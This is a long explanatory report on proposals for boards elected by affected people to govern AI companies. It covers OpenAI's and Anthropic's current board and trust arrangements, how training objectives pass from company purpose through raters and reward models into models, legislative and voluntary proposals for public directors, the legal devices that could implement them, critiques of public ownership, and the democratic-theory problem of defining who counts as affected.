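# Elected boards of affected people in the governance of AI companies

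## How AI companies are governed and who sets training objectives now

An elected board of affected people is a proposed way to govern an AI company. The people whose lives the company's AI systems change would elect the board. It would decide what good the company's AI should do and for whom, set what the company trains its models to do, and have the power to remove the technical staff (the researchers, engineers and technical managers who design, train and test the models). No AI company has such a board, and the closest published proposals include only some of these elements. Much of the evidence on how one might work comes from elected and lay boards in other fields.

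In this report, affected people are those whose interests an AI system's outputs change, whether or not they use it. One example is a patient whose doctor asks a chatbot about her symptoms. Standing is a recognised claim to take part in a decision, here by voting for the board or having a representative on it. It differs from legal standing, which is the right to sue. Benefit means what good AI should do, and for whom, as stated in a company's purpose or a board's mandate. A training objective is what training rewards a model for doing, including the written rules and human judgements from which developers build the reward.

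A patient whose doctor uses an AI model has an interest in what the model tells the doctor, but no standing in the company that trained it. The influence she would gain from a vote depends on who appoints the company's directors now and how much of the training their decisions control.

### What a company board does

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions (mergers, new shares, heavy borrowing) and leave the rest to managers. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation's whole business under its board's direction. Their directors could therefore decide in principle how to train a model, but they mostly delegate that decision.

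Directors also owe a legal duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Courts seldom overturn a decision that directors made honestly and with adequate information.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh more than stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists those interests alongside the best interests of "those materially affected by our conduct" and the company's stated public benefit of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter.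 He argued that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than the price.

The directors must therefore already balance the patient's interests against others, but she cannot enforce this requirement. Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person. Section 367 allows only stockholders to sue over the balancing, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

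### Who chooses OpenAI's directors

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, although it received 26 percent of the shares in the October 2025 restructuring. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and investors held the rest.

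OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the Foundation's board would have sole power to appoint the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock. The campaign group Not For Private Gain noted that the Foundation's power to dismiss directors is not exclusive, so others may also be able to remove them. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A listing would bring in new shareholders, but they would have no power to appoint directors while the agreement stands.

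The Foundation has no shareholders. Its sitting directors choose new directors, as is usual in a charity without voting members. OpenAI's account of its structure lists eight directors: Bret Taylor as chair, six other independent directors, and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Seven of the eight, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so most of the people with the power to dismiss the Group's directors were Group directors themselves.

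OpenAI has slightly reduced the overlap between the Foundation's and the Group's boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), so does Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026. Both attend the Group's board as nonvoting observers. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

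Kolter's committee holds the strongest check in the arrangement, the power to order OpenAI to halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general also secured a term barring the Group's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. Unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal safety group. It is hard for outsiders to know how often the committee has stepped in. Aprill complained that companies like OpenAI have to publish very little about how they govern themselves, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) was still waiting for OpenAI's first report since the restructuring.

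### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic completed its first public share offering on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its charter splits control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors through a single share that carries no claim on profits. When the trust was created in 2023, it could elect one of five directors and was due to elect a majority later (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

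The trust now has that majority on paper, with four of the seven seats. The founders control the other three through their own special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. The trust can fill only three of its four seats on its own authority. It nominates the fourth director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, Boston 25 News reported. That director could break a tie between the trust's other three directors and the founders' three.

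In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counted three directors from the trust, three from the shareholders and one empty trust seat in early October, before the new charter. The vacancy mattered a good deal because it left the board evenly divided, with ties going to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

For a comparison with an elected board, the trustees matter more than the directors they pick. The trust has five places, one vacant at the time of the offering. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus, sitting trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals"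 in his interview with Stokel-Walker.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer among them. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) explained that the trust picks trustees for their expertise, and that they own no Anthropic equity and are independent of its management and investors. This makes them financially independent of the company but not answerable to the patient, who can neither nominate a trustee nor vote one out.

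The trust's power is also indirect. It cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. It can only change directors, and the new ones would have to act. Gadinis doubted that the trustees could even remove a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by an AI commentator, goes further, concluding that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops looked for it, so the trust's exact powers are hard to check.

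Buying shares would not give the patient much influence either. Anthropic warned investors that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

### From company purpose to trained behaviour

A company might want its model to admit uncertainty when a doctor asks about a drug interaction. This would be one of thousands of training objectives, and several people or teams would handle it before it changed what the model does.

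Training objectives start from the company's purpose, which the founders wrote into the charter and which the board and stockholders can amend. A purpose such as benefiting humanity is too general to determine what a model should say about drug interactions. Employees decide such details when they write the model constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave (OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec). Senior managers are responsible for the text. They may ask outsiders for comments, and they decide which to accept.

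Developers next collect judgements of the model's answers. For example, they give the model a question about combining two drugs, collect two answers, and ask a rater which is better. The rater may be a contractor following guidelines written by staff, or another AI model that has been given the constitution. Suppose one answer is a confident assurance that the combination is safe, and the other is a warning that the evidence is thin, with a list of what to check. A rater with good guidelines picks the second, but a hurried rater may well pick the first because it reads better. Staff choose the questions, guidelines and raters, and those choices can matter as much as the wording of the constitution.

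The developers then turn many such choices into a number. They train a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score answers, so that its scores predict the raters' preferences. In the standard method the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Who the raters were drops out of sight at this stage: if they disagreed because they had different interests, a single reward model records only a narrower gap between the scores.

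In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so training maximises roughly $r - \beta D$, where $r$ is the score, $D$ measures the drift and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also add other rewards, such as one for code that passes its tests. The engineers who set $\beta$ and the mix of rewards decide how much weight admitting uncertainty gets relative to everything else the model is learning. If it gets little weight, the model may continue to sound certain even if the constitution calls for admitting uncertainty.

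The company then tests the model and decides whether to release it. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision, subject to the safety committee. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

Directors therefore act mainly at the start and end of this process, on the purpose and sometimes on the release, while technical staff and their managers make most of the decisions in between. If affected people elected every director of OpenAI or Anthropic and the board went on working as boards usually do, the patient would have a say over who runs the company but very little over what the doctor's chatbot learns. A power to set training objectives would involve the board in those intermediate decisions. The power to remove technical staff would also be new, since boards ordinarily dismiss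 chief executives, as OpenAI's briefly did with Altman in 2023, and leave decisions about engineers to their managers.

### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in 2026 to bring in outside evaluators. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that step, the news agency ANI reported the same month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Mowshowitz found the same limit in Anthropic's share filing six weeks later, which committed the company to take on the evaluators by itself but to do the rest only if the whole industry did.

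On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

Embedded evaluators may find things that a company would rather not look for, and auditors can check whether the company follows its own procedures. Both would help an elected board, which would otherwise depend on the technical staff for information. But neither pledge gives affected people a vote on who the evaluators or auditors are or what they look for.

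The board committee's members are directors, who reach the board by the routes already described, so having a committee doesn't change who chooses them. *Who controls powerful AI?*, in The Standard, reported that by October Anthropic had a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected both, and no one outside it, including patients, had a vote.

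## Proposals for public boards and the legal routes to them

In 2016, the year after he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that the organisation planned to let "wide swaths of the world" choose the members of a board to govern it. He added that if he were not part of the project, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later quoted the remark alongside a May 2024 OpenAI announcement in *Sam Altman, then and now*, and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world".

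OpenAI never held such an election. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* reports that by 2023 Altman was instead describing a document, written by representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions, that would set out what AI systems should and should not do. Developers would work from it. Affected people, such as patients, would then influence the document only through their governments. OpenAI paid for experiments in gathering public input that year, but One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* points out that the results never bound the company. In May 2024, OpenAI announced a safety committee made up of its own directors, including Altman. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter now chairs it.

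Altman had said who would elect the board but left its powers open. Most later proposals are clearer about the board's powers than about who would vote.

### Who would choose, and what they could decide

The current proposal closest to an elected board comes from Abdul El-Sayed, a former Michigan health official who won a US Senate seat in November 2026 (CBS News, 2026). His campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), would require companies that build the most capable models to become public benefit corporations. Voters would elect, or public authorities would appoint, "50%+1" of each board. Those directors could not later work for major technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up any controlling interests in AI developers.

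The plan leaves the choice between election and appointment open and does not define the electorate, which is presumably American. The exact share of seats also matters, because 50%+1 of a ten-member board means six public directors, who could outvote the rest and order managers to reward a model for telling doctors when the evidence on a drug interaction is thin. El-Sayed asked for "at least 50%" instead in September, according to CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*. That minimum would give the public five of the ten seats, enough to block a motion but not to pass one.

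El-Sayed's plan cites as precedents Norway's role on the board of the energy company Equinor, America's public utility commissions, and the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve. These precedents support public appointment better than they support election. Commercial banks elect half of the public-interest directors at the regional Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve's governors appoint the other half. Voters elect utility commissioners in about ten states, but those commissioners regulate companies and don't sit on their boards.

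Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825, would give the government influence over company boards through share ownership. Under the text published by Sanders's office, a covered company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury half of every class. According to *An End to AI Competition*, American Action Forum's critique of the bill, a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. A shareholder who owned 10 percent of the company before the tax would own 5 percent afterward.

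The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics or AI services. Developing a model would count as an AI service if its training used more computing power than a threshold the Commerce secretary would adjust each year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

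A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The public would not elect its seven commissioners. The President would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists a chair, a vice chair and five members who represent labour, privacy, public safety, AI safety expertise and experience in managing large funds. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same political party.

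The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. With this list, Congress would in effect define benefit. The commission could interpret the five goals and decide how to trade them off, but could not replace them.

The commission would also name directors at each company. Before he published the bill, Sanders promised the public "an equal representation on each company's board", as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). If that means half the seats, the public's directors could veto a plan but would need at least one private director's vote to pass their own. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, similarly describes the commission's votes as a way to block harmful decisions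 and push for helpful ones. A patient in Ohio could influence the commission and its directors by voting for a president and senators, but a patient in Kenya whose doctor may use the same chatbot would have no influence.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill has one sponsor and went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, according to AP's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race*. That somewhat improves the odds of passage, but the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and President Trump could veto a new version.

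Other designs depend on the company's consent. *Shared Code*, a 2024 note to AI companies from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, proposes a stakeholder council with a rotating membership of experts and members of the public. The company would refer its most divisive questions to the council, whose decisions "may or may not be binding". The council might hold a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does. One seat would give the council a say in the largest decisions, but the other directors could outvote it.

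The same note suggests a stronger device, the golden share, which can outvote all others on specified matters. An outside organisation would hold it and could block particular kinds of violation of the company's mission. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, recommended democratic oversight of developers' decisions as one way to spread control over AI without publishing dangerous models for anyone to modify. In their version of the golden share, the holder is a trust with a committee elected by stakeholders or chosen by lottery. This is the only voluntary design that combines a possible election with a binding vote.

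A golden share mostly lets its holder block decisions. If it covered releases, the committee could block the release of a model that sounds too certain about drug interactions. It could not order the engineers to reward the model for admitting uncertainty, although the threat of a veto might persuade them to.

One Project, an organisation co-founded by the software entrepreneur Justin Rosenstein, wants the public to hold a governing share in large AI companies through bodies that no administration controls. It also proposes a Global AI Assembly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should serve and which risks are unacceptable, and an expert body that answers to them would turn those decisions into technical standards. One Project explicitly prefers selection by lot to elections (members are chosen at random from a population, usually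 with adjustments to match its make-up). *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes a similar but smaller proposal, in which a randomly selected council would choose model constitutions for federal contractors.

One Project argues that the public is ready, citing polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules. We can infer little from this about support for an elected board, because helping to set rules is very different from governing companies.

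| Proposal | Who chooses the members | Whom they would represent | What they could bind a company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's remark, 2016 | People across the world, by election | The world's population | Left open |
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Stakeholders by election, or a lottery | The company's stakeholders | Decisions on the matters that a golden share covers |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2024 | Left open; experts and members of the public rotate | The public, or a defined group of stakeholders | Possibly nothing; possibly one board vote |
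| One Project, 2026 | A lottery | The public, from local to global level | Goals and limits for AI, backed by governing shares and regulation |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | The President, from Congress's list, with Senate approval | The American public | Whatever half the votes can block; its directors must pursue five goals |
| El-Sayed's plan, June 2026 | Voters or public authorities | The public, presumably American | Anything a board majority can decide |

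None of these proposals gives its public members a direct power to remove technical staff. El-Sayed's directors would come closest, because a board majority can replace the chief executive, who can dismiss engineers. The same majority could set training objectives, but the plan includes no instruction to do so. One Project's assemblies would have the clearest power to define benefit. One Project summarizes the division of work as "Citizens don't write the code," and the assemblies would leave training to experts.

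### How people who own nothing could elect directors

All of these schemes need a legal device that separates control of a company from a claim on its profits. In an Arizona State law journal article on OpenAI and Anthropic, Weiss (2026) calls structures that do this for the public's benefit "Aligned Structuring". The four main ways to do it differ in how easily someone could undo them, what the directors would owe the people who elected them, and who could go to court.

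Delaware law lets a company's charter create a class of shares with its own right to elect directors. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation both rely on such a class. A class can also carry extra votes. The Collective Intelligence Project recounts that the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten times the votes of common stock when it went public in 2021. For a board of affected people, the company would issue a share to an association or trust, and the voters would instruct it whom to elect.

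Existing stockholders would have to approve the new class, so founders with a majority of the votes could refuse. Once the class existed, it would be fairly hard to remove. Removal would require a charter amendment, which the directors propose and the stockholders vote on. If an amendment would damage the rights of one class, that class must also approve it separately, so the body with the special share could veto its own abolition. Delaware courts have sometimes let companies avoid such vetoes through a merger, so the charter would need to extend the veto to mergers explicitly.

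Under Delaware law, a director elected this way would owe the same duties as any other director, to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, and would not be a delegate of the people who elected her. If a director elected by patients voted to drop a profitable feature because patients asked her to, a stockholder could accuse her of disloyalty. In a public benefit corporation she would have a good defence, because the statute requires her to weigh the interests of people the company affects. The statute protects her decision if she was informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. The same protection would cover a director who promised the patients a great deal and then voted with management.

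A drafter could easily overlook the problem of legal standing. A single golden share with no claim on profits falls short of the minimum stake that Delaware requires of stockholders who sue over how directors balance these interests. Its holder could sue if the company refused to seat its directors, but probably not if those directors ignored the people who elected them. At least in a listed company, the holder could solve this cheaply by also owning $2 million of ordinary stock. The patients would still have to persuade the holder to sue.

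A **purpose trust** could hold the special share. It serves a stated purpose, and in some states, including Delaware, it can last indefinitely. An ordinary trust is a poor fit because it needs beneficiaries, the people for whom the trustees manage the property. The Collective Intelligence Project considers a perpetual purpose trust better than a nonprofit at locking in a company's values, and cites the clothing company Patagonia, which moved its ownership into one.

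A trust's founding document, the deed, sets out how trustees are chosen and who can change the deed. At Anthropic, sitting trustees choose new ones, but a deed could instead let affected people elect them. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The same clause in an elected trust would let stockholders change the body meant to restrain them.

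Trustees owe their duties to the trust's purpose, while the directors they elect owe theirs to the company. If these duties conflict, the trustees' main sanction is to replace the directors. The trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so the deed normally names an enforcer who can take them to court. If it doesn't, a court can usually appoint one. Naming an elected committee or a patients' association as enforcer may be the most direct way to give affected people legal standing.

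Timing is the main difficulty. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that a company which waits too long may be unable to adopt a trust without upsetting powerful stakeholders, and that investors remain wary of trusts. It also thinks public benefit status offers weak protection on its own, citing the online marketplace Etsy, which investors pressured into giving up its plan to become a public benefit corporation.

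A charity can have **voting members** who elect its board, as many clubs and associations do, but the OpenAI Foundation does not. If the Foundation admitted affected people as voting members, they would elect its directors and, through them, OpenAI Group's. This single rule change would alter who controls the whole company without requiring a new share class. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the present arrangement, would probably expect a say in the change.

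In a Delaware corporation without stock, the board can amend the charter by itself unless the charter requires the members' approval. A board could therefore take the vote away from the members who elected it. To prevent this, the founders have to write a members' veto over amendments into the charter at the start.

Directors of a charity owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose. Patients who won a majority on the board of OpenAI's Foundation could not use its money for their own advantage, though they could argue that safer medical answers serve humanity. The attorney general enforces the purpose, and members can usually sue on the organisation's behalf. A patient who has no legal standing as an affected person might therefore gain standing by becoming a member.

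The first three routes require a company's founders or directors to give up power, but Congress could take it from them by statute. American Action Forum notes that Sanders's bill would override a company's own rules on who must approve new shares. The company would also have to pay the tax in shares of each existing class, in exact proportion. Read literally, that clause would cover the special shares that now control AI companies. Anthropic would have to issue the Treasury a share matching the trust's single share, and the commission could then deadlock the trust's elections. Matching shares would also be required for the founders' special share and OpenAI's special class.

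The bill would also change directors' duties. According to text quoted by American Action Forum, the commission's directors would have to advance its goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Shareholders could not hold them liable for doing so, and the immunity would extend to private directors who voted with them. This would protect a director representing patients from the accusation of disloyalty they would face under ordinary law. It would not help a patient who thinks that the public's directors have neglected the goals.

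A later majority in Congress could repeal the law that created a statutory board. Companies would probably also argue in court that the tax takes their owners' property without compensation. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court has required that people who exercise significant federal authority be appointed as the Constitution prescribes. A commission that votes trillions of dollars' worth of federal shares looks like such an authority, so electing its members might well be unconstitutional. El-Sayed's directors would have a better chance of surviving a challenge, because they would exercise a company's powers. No court has ruled on anything quite like either scheme.

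A golden share held by an elected purpose trust is probably the most durable of these arrangements for a willing company, because the trust can veto its own removal and its deed can name an enforcer to act for affected people. Only a statute can impose an elected board on a company that doesn't want one.

### The case against public ownership

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, agree with the senator's aims but think his method would defeat them. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator, and Bruce Schneier is a security technologist.) They object that a government that owns half a company wants it to grow. If the chip maker Nvidia went from $5 trillion to $10 trillion in value, the public's holding would double, and the fund's managers would back chip sales as keenly as any private investor. The government might then loosen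 regulation, suppress competition or encourage careless uses of AI. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in shares.

The planned payments to the public make this worry concrete. Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion, so a 5 percent distribution would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A safety rule that cut valuations by a tenth would then cost each person about $100 a year. That would matter even more to an elected board than to the commission, because the board's voters would receive the payments. Large dividends to fund the payments also looked unlikely in June, when TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* described OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making. Selling shares to raise the cash would tend to reduce the public's votes.

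The main evidence for the objection comes from Norway and is weaker than it looks. Sanders and Schneier argue that the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener. But the fund is not allowed to own more than 10 percent of any listed company, so it has never had enough votes to steer one. TAG24 reports that critics have also raised this cap against the senator. Equinor is a better test because the Norwegian state owns about two-thirds of it, separately from the fund, and it is still mainly an oil and gas business. Sanders and Schneier's conclusion may therefore be right, though Equinor may also have stayed in oil and gas because Norwegian voters want the revenue.

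Sanders and Schneier wrote ten days before the bill appeared, and the bill addresses part of what they said. They compared the fund with public employees' pension funds, whose managers have a legal duty to seek returns. The commission's directors would instead have a duty to put the public goals ahead of profit whenever the two conflicted. It is hard to say how well that duty would withstand pressure to maintain a popular annual payment, especially since solvency is one of the goals.

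WKAR's *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (2026) reported that El-Sayed faced the same objection from a student at Michigan State University and replied that a firewall would have to keep essential public functions from relying on the money. A firewall could protect a school budget, but it would not change the interest of voters expecting the annual dividend that El-Sayed's plan would pay every American. But his plan for boards does not strictly need the dividend. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's* also separates the two, describing public governance as a step beyond public ownership. A law could give the public a majority of the board without any share of the profits, and a golden share can work the same way. Either would avoid most of Sanders and Schneier's objections to ownership.

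They would rather deal with the money and the control separately. Governments would share the wealth through taxes, such as a levy on data centres' energy use, and influence how companies build AI by developing public models that private ones have to match or beat to win business. Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public supercomputers, though they concede that it doesn't seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models on performance. A public model would help the patient only if her doctor switched to it, or if the competition made the company improve its own.

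American Action Forum worries more about who would give the orders. It expects political favouritism, with companies choosing AI suppliers for their ties to the White House and private directors changing their votes for fear of retaliation. The criticism is fair for a commission whose members the President nominates, even with Congress's list and a cap on party seats. The worry isn't hypothetical, since the federal government already holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, obtained as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. But the criticism applies much less to trustees whom affected people elect. One Project makes a similar point, insisting that the bodies holding public stakes must be structurally independent of any administration.

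American Action Forum also objects that one commission would have directors at every large AI company, all pursuing the same goals. Competing companies could coordinate through them. To prevent such coordination, federal antitrust law bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The forum goes too far when it says that common ownership of competitors is generally illegal, since index funds routinely own shares in rival companies. Unlike the commission, though, index funds do not name half the board. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

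Public boards appeal to people worried about safety because they could allow some coordination between companies. One Project argues that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals, and that only rules binding all of them can end the race. Public directors at several companies might agree to delay a dangerous kind of model, but under Sanders's bill that agreement could count as coordinating competitive conduct. In that case, the public would hold half of every company but have no lawful way to slow them down together. A board elected for a single company would face a worse version of this problem, because it could restrain only that company's engineers.

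The version of public ownership that now has support in the White House involves much less control. TAG24 reported that Trump has considered buying shares in AI companies and that his officials disagree about what to do with them, with the Treasury secretary wanting to fund children's savings accounts and the Commerce secretary a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI has offered the government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). A stake of that size would give the public some of the gains, but the public could not elect any directors as long as the Foundation appoints them all.

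## Who counts as affected

An elected board needs a list of voters before its first election, and the existing proposals leave that list vague. Affected people cannot settle this by vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Countries seldom have to decide who belongs in the electorate, since each generation inherits one along with the borders. An AI company has users in most countries but no territory or citizens, so its founders, or a legislature, would have to define the electorate from scratch. Few theorists accept that any electorate will do as long as its members vote fairly. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that Rhodesia, where a white minority held power, would then count as a democracy. By the same reasoning, a company could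 let its own engineers elect the board and call the result democratic.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined plans to build AI systems on society's combined moral views. He argued that designers cannot avoid making three ethical choices of their own: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those people think) and aggregation (how to combine their views into one). Standing has to come first because the later choices cannot make up for leaving people out. If a survey about hiring software goes only to employers, a better questionnaire or a fairer way of averaging the answers will not add job applicants' views.

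### Three answers to the boundary problem

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all needs the approval of all. They credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find but also raised doubts about it. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. A patient in Kenya whose doctor consults an American chatbot has much the same claim to a say in the decisions of the company that trained it.

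The all-subjected principle would give a say only to people whom a decision binds, through orders from an authority or the threat of penalties. A state binds its residents in both ways. An AI company gives orders to its employees, but nobody orders the patient to follow the chatbot's advice or fines her for ignoring it. On a strict reading, the principle would exclude nearly everyone the board is meant to serve.

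Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, thinks this narrowness is too serious a drawback, because even powerful states no longer control many of the forces that shape their citizens' lives. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, tried to construct the most credible version of the all-subjected principle, but concluded that it still has serious difficulties and may work best as part of the all-affected principle.

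The third answer is affinity, the idea that people who share a nation, a culture or a history should decide together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared nationality makes people more willing to accept the sacrifices that come with collective decisions, but different nations often live on the same land. Patients in Ohio and Kenya may use the same chatbot but have little else in common. Affinity can help a drafter predict where an election will run smoothly, for example among nurses who already have a union, but it is not a good reason to leave out people who have no such group.

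### From actual effects to nearly everyone

Goodin argues for using the all-affected principle instead of borders to decide who governs together. Neighbours usually govern themselves together because they affect one another, so living nearby is only a stand-in for having interests that interact. When neighbours and people with interacting interests are different groups, the interests should decide. He uses similar reasoning against the all-subjected principle, because a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but also affects foreign ones.

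Deciding which effects count is harder. Suppose a company's model screens job applications for 1,000 employers. In one year, 100,000 people apply through it, 10,000 of whom are disabled. The company pays 500 data labellers to judge sample applications and trains the model on their judgements. The model passes 1,000 of the disabled applicants (10 percent) and 19,000 of the other 90,000 (about 21 percent) on to an interview. The rates differ because the model marks down breaks in a work history, which many of the disabled applicants have because of medical treatment.

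The board must decide whether to stop rewarding the model for doing this. Suppose the change would bring both groups to 20 percent and leave the number of interviews the same. A thousand more disabled applicants would get an interview, and a thousand other applicants would lose one.

If only people whom the decision actually affects may vote, the electorate depends on the result. If the board makes the change, those 2,000 people should have been the voters. If it keeps the present rule, nobody's position changes, so nobody had a right to vote. The company cannot draw up the list of voters until after the decision, but the decision might depend on who is on the list. Goodin calls this version of the principle incoherent.

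Goodin therefore turns to possible effects. With the present situation as the baseline, the electorate includes everyone whose position would change under at least one possible outcome. That brings in the employers and all 100,000 applicants, since nobody knows in advance who would gain or lose. But someone also has to decide which options the board considers, and these might include favouring local applicants, selling the model to landlords to screen tenants, or closing the company. Each option brings in more people, and almost anything could go on the agenda. He concludes that the principle would ideally mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

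He accepts that nobody could run such a system. His second-best solution is a body of international law that would let people claim compensation when others' decisions harm them.

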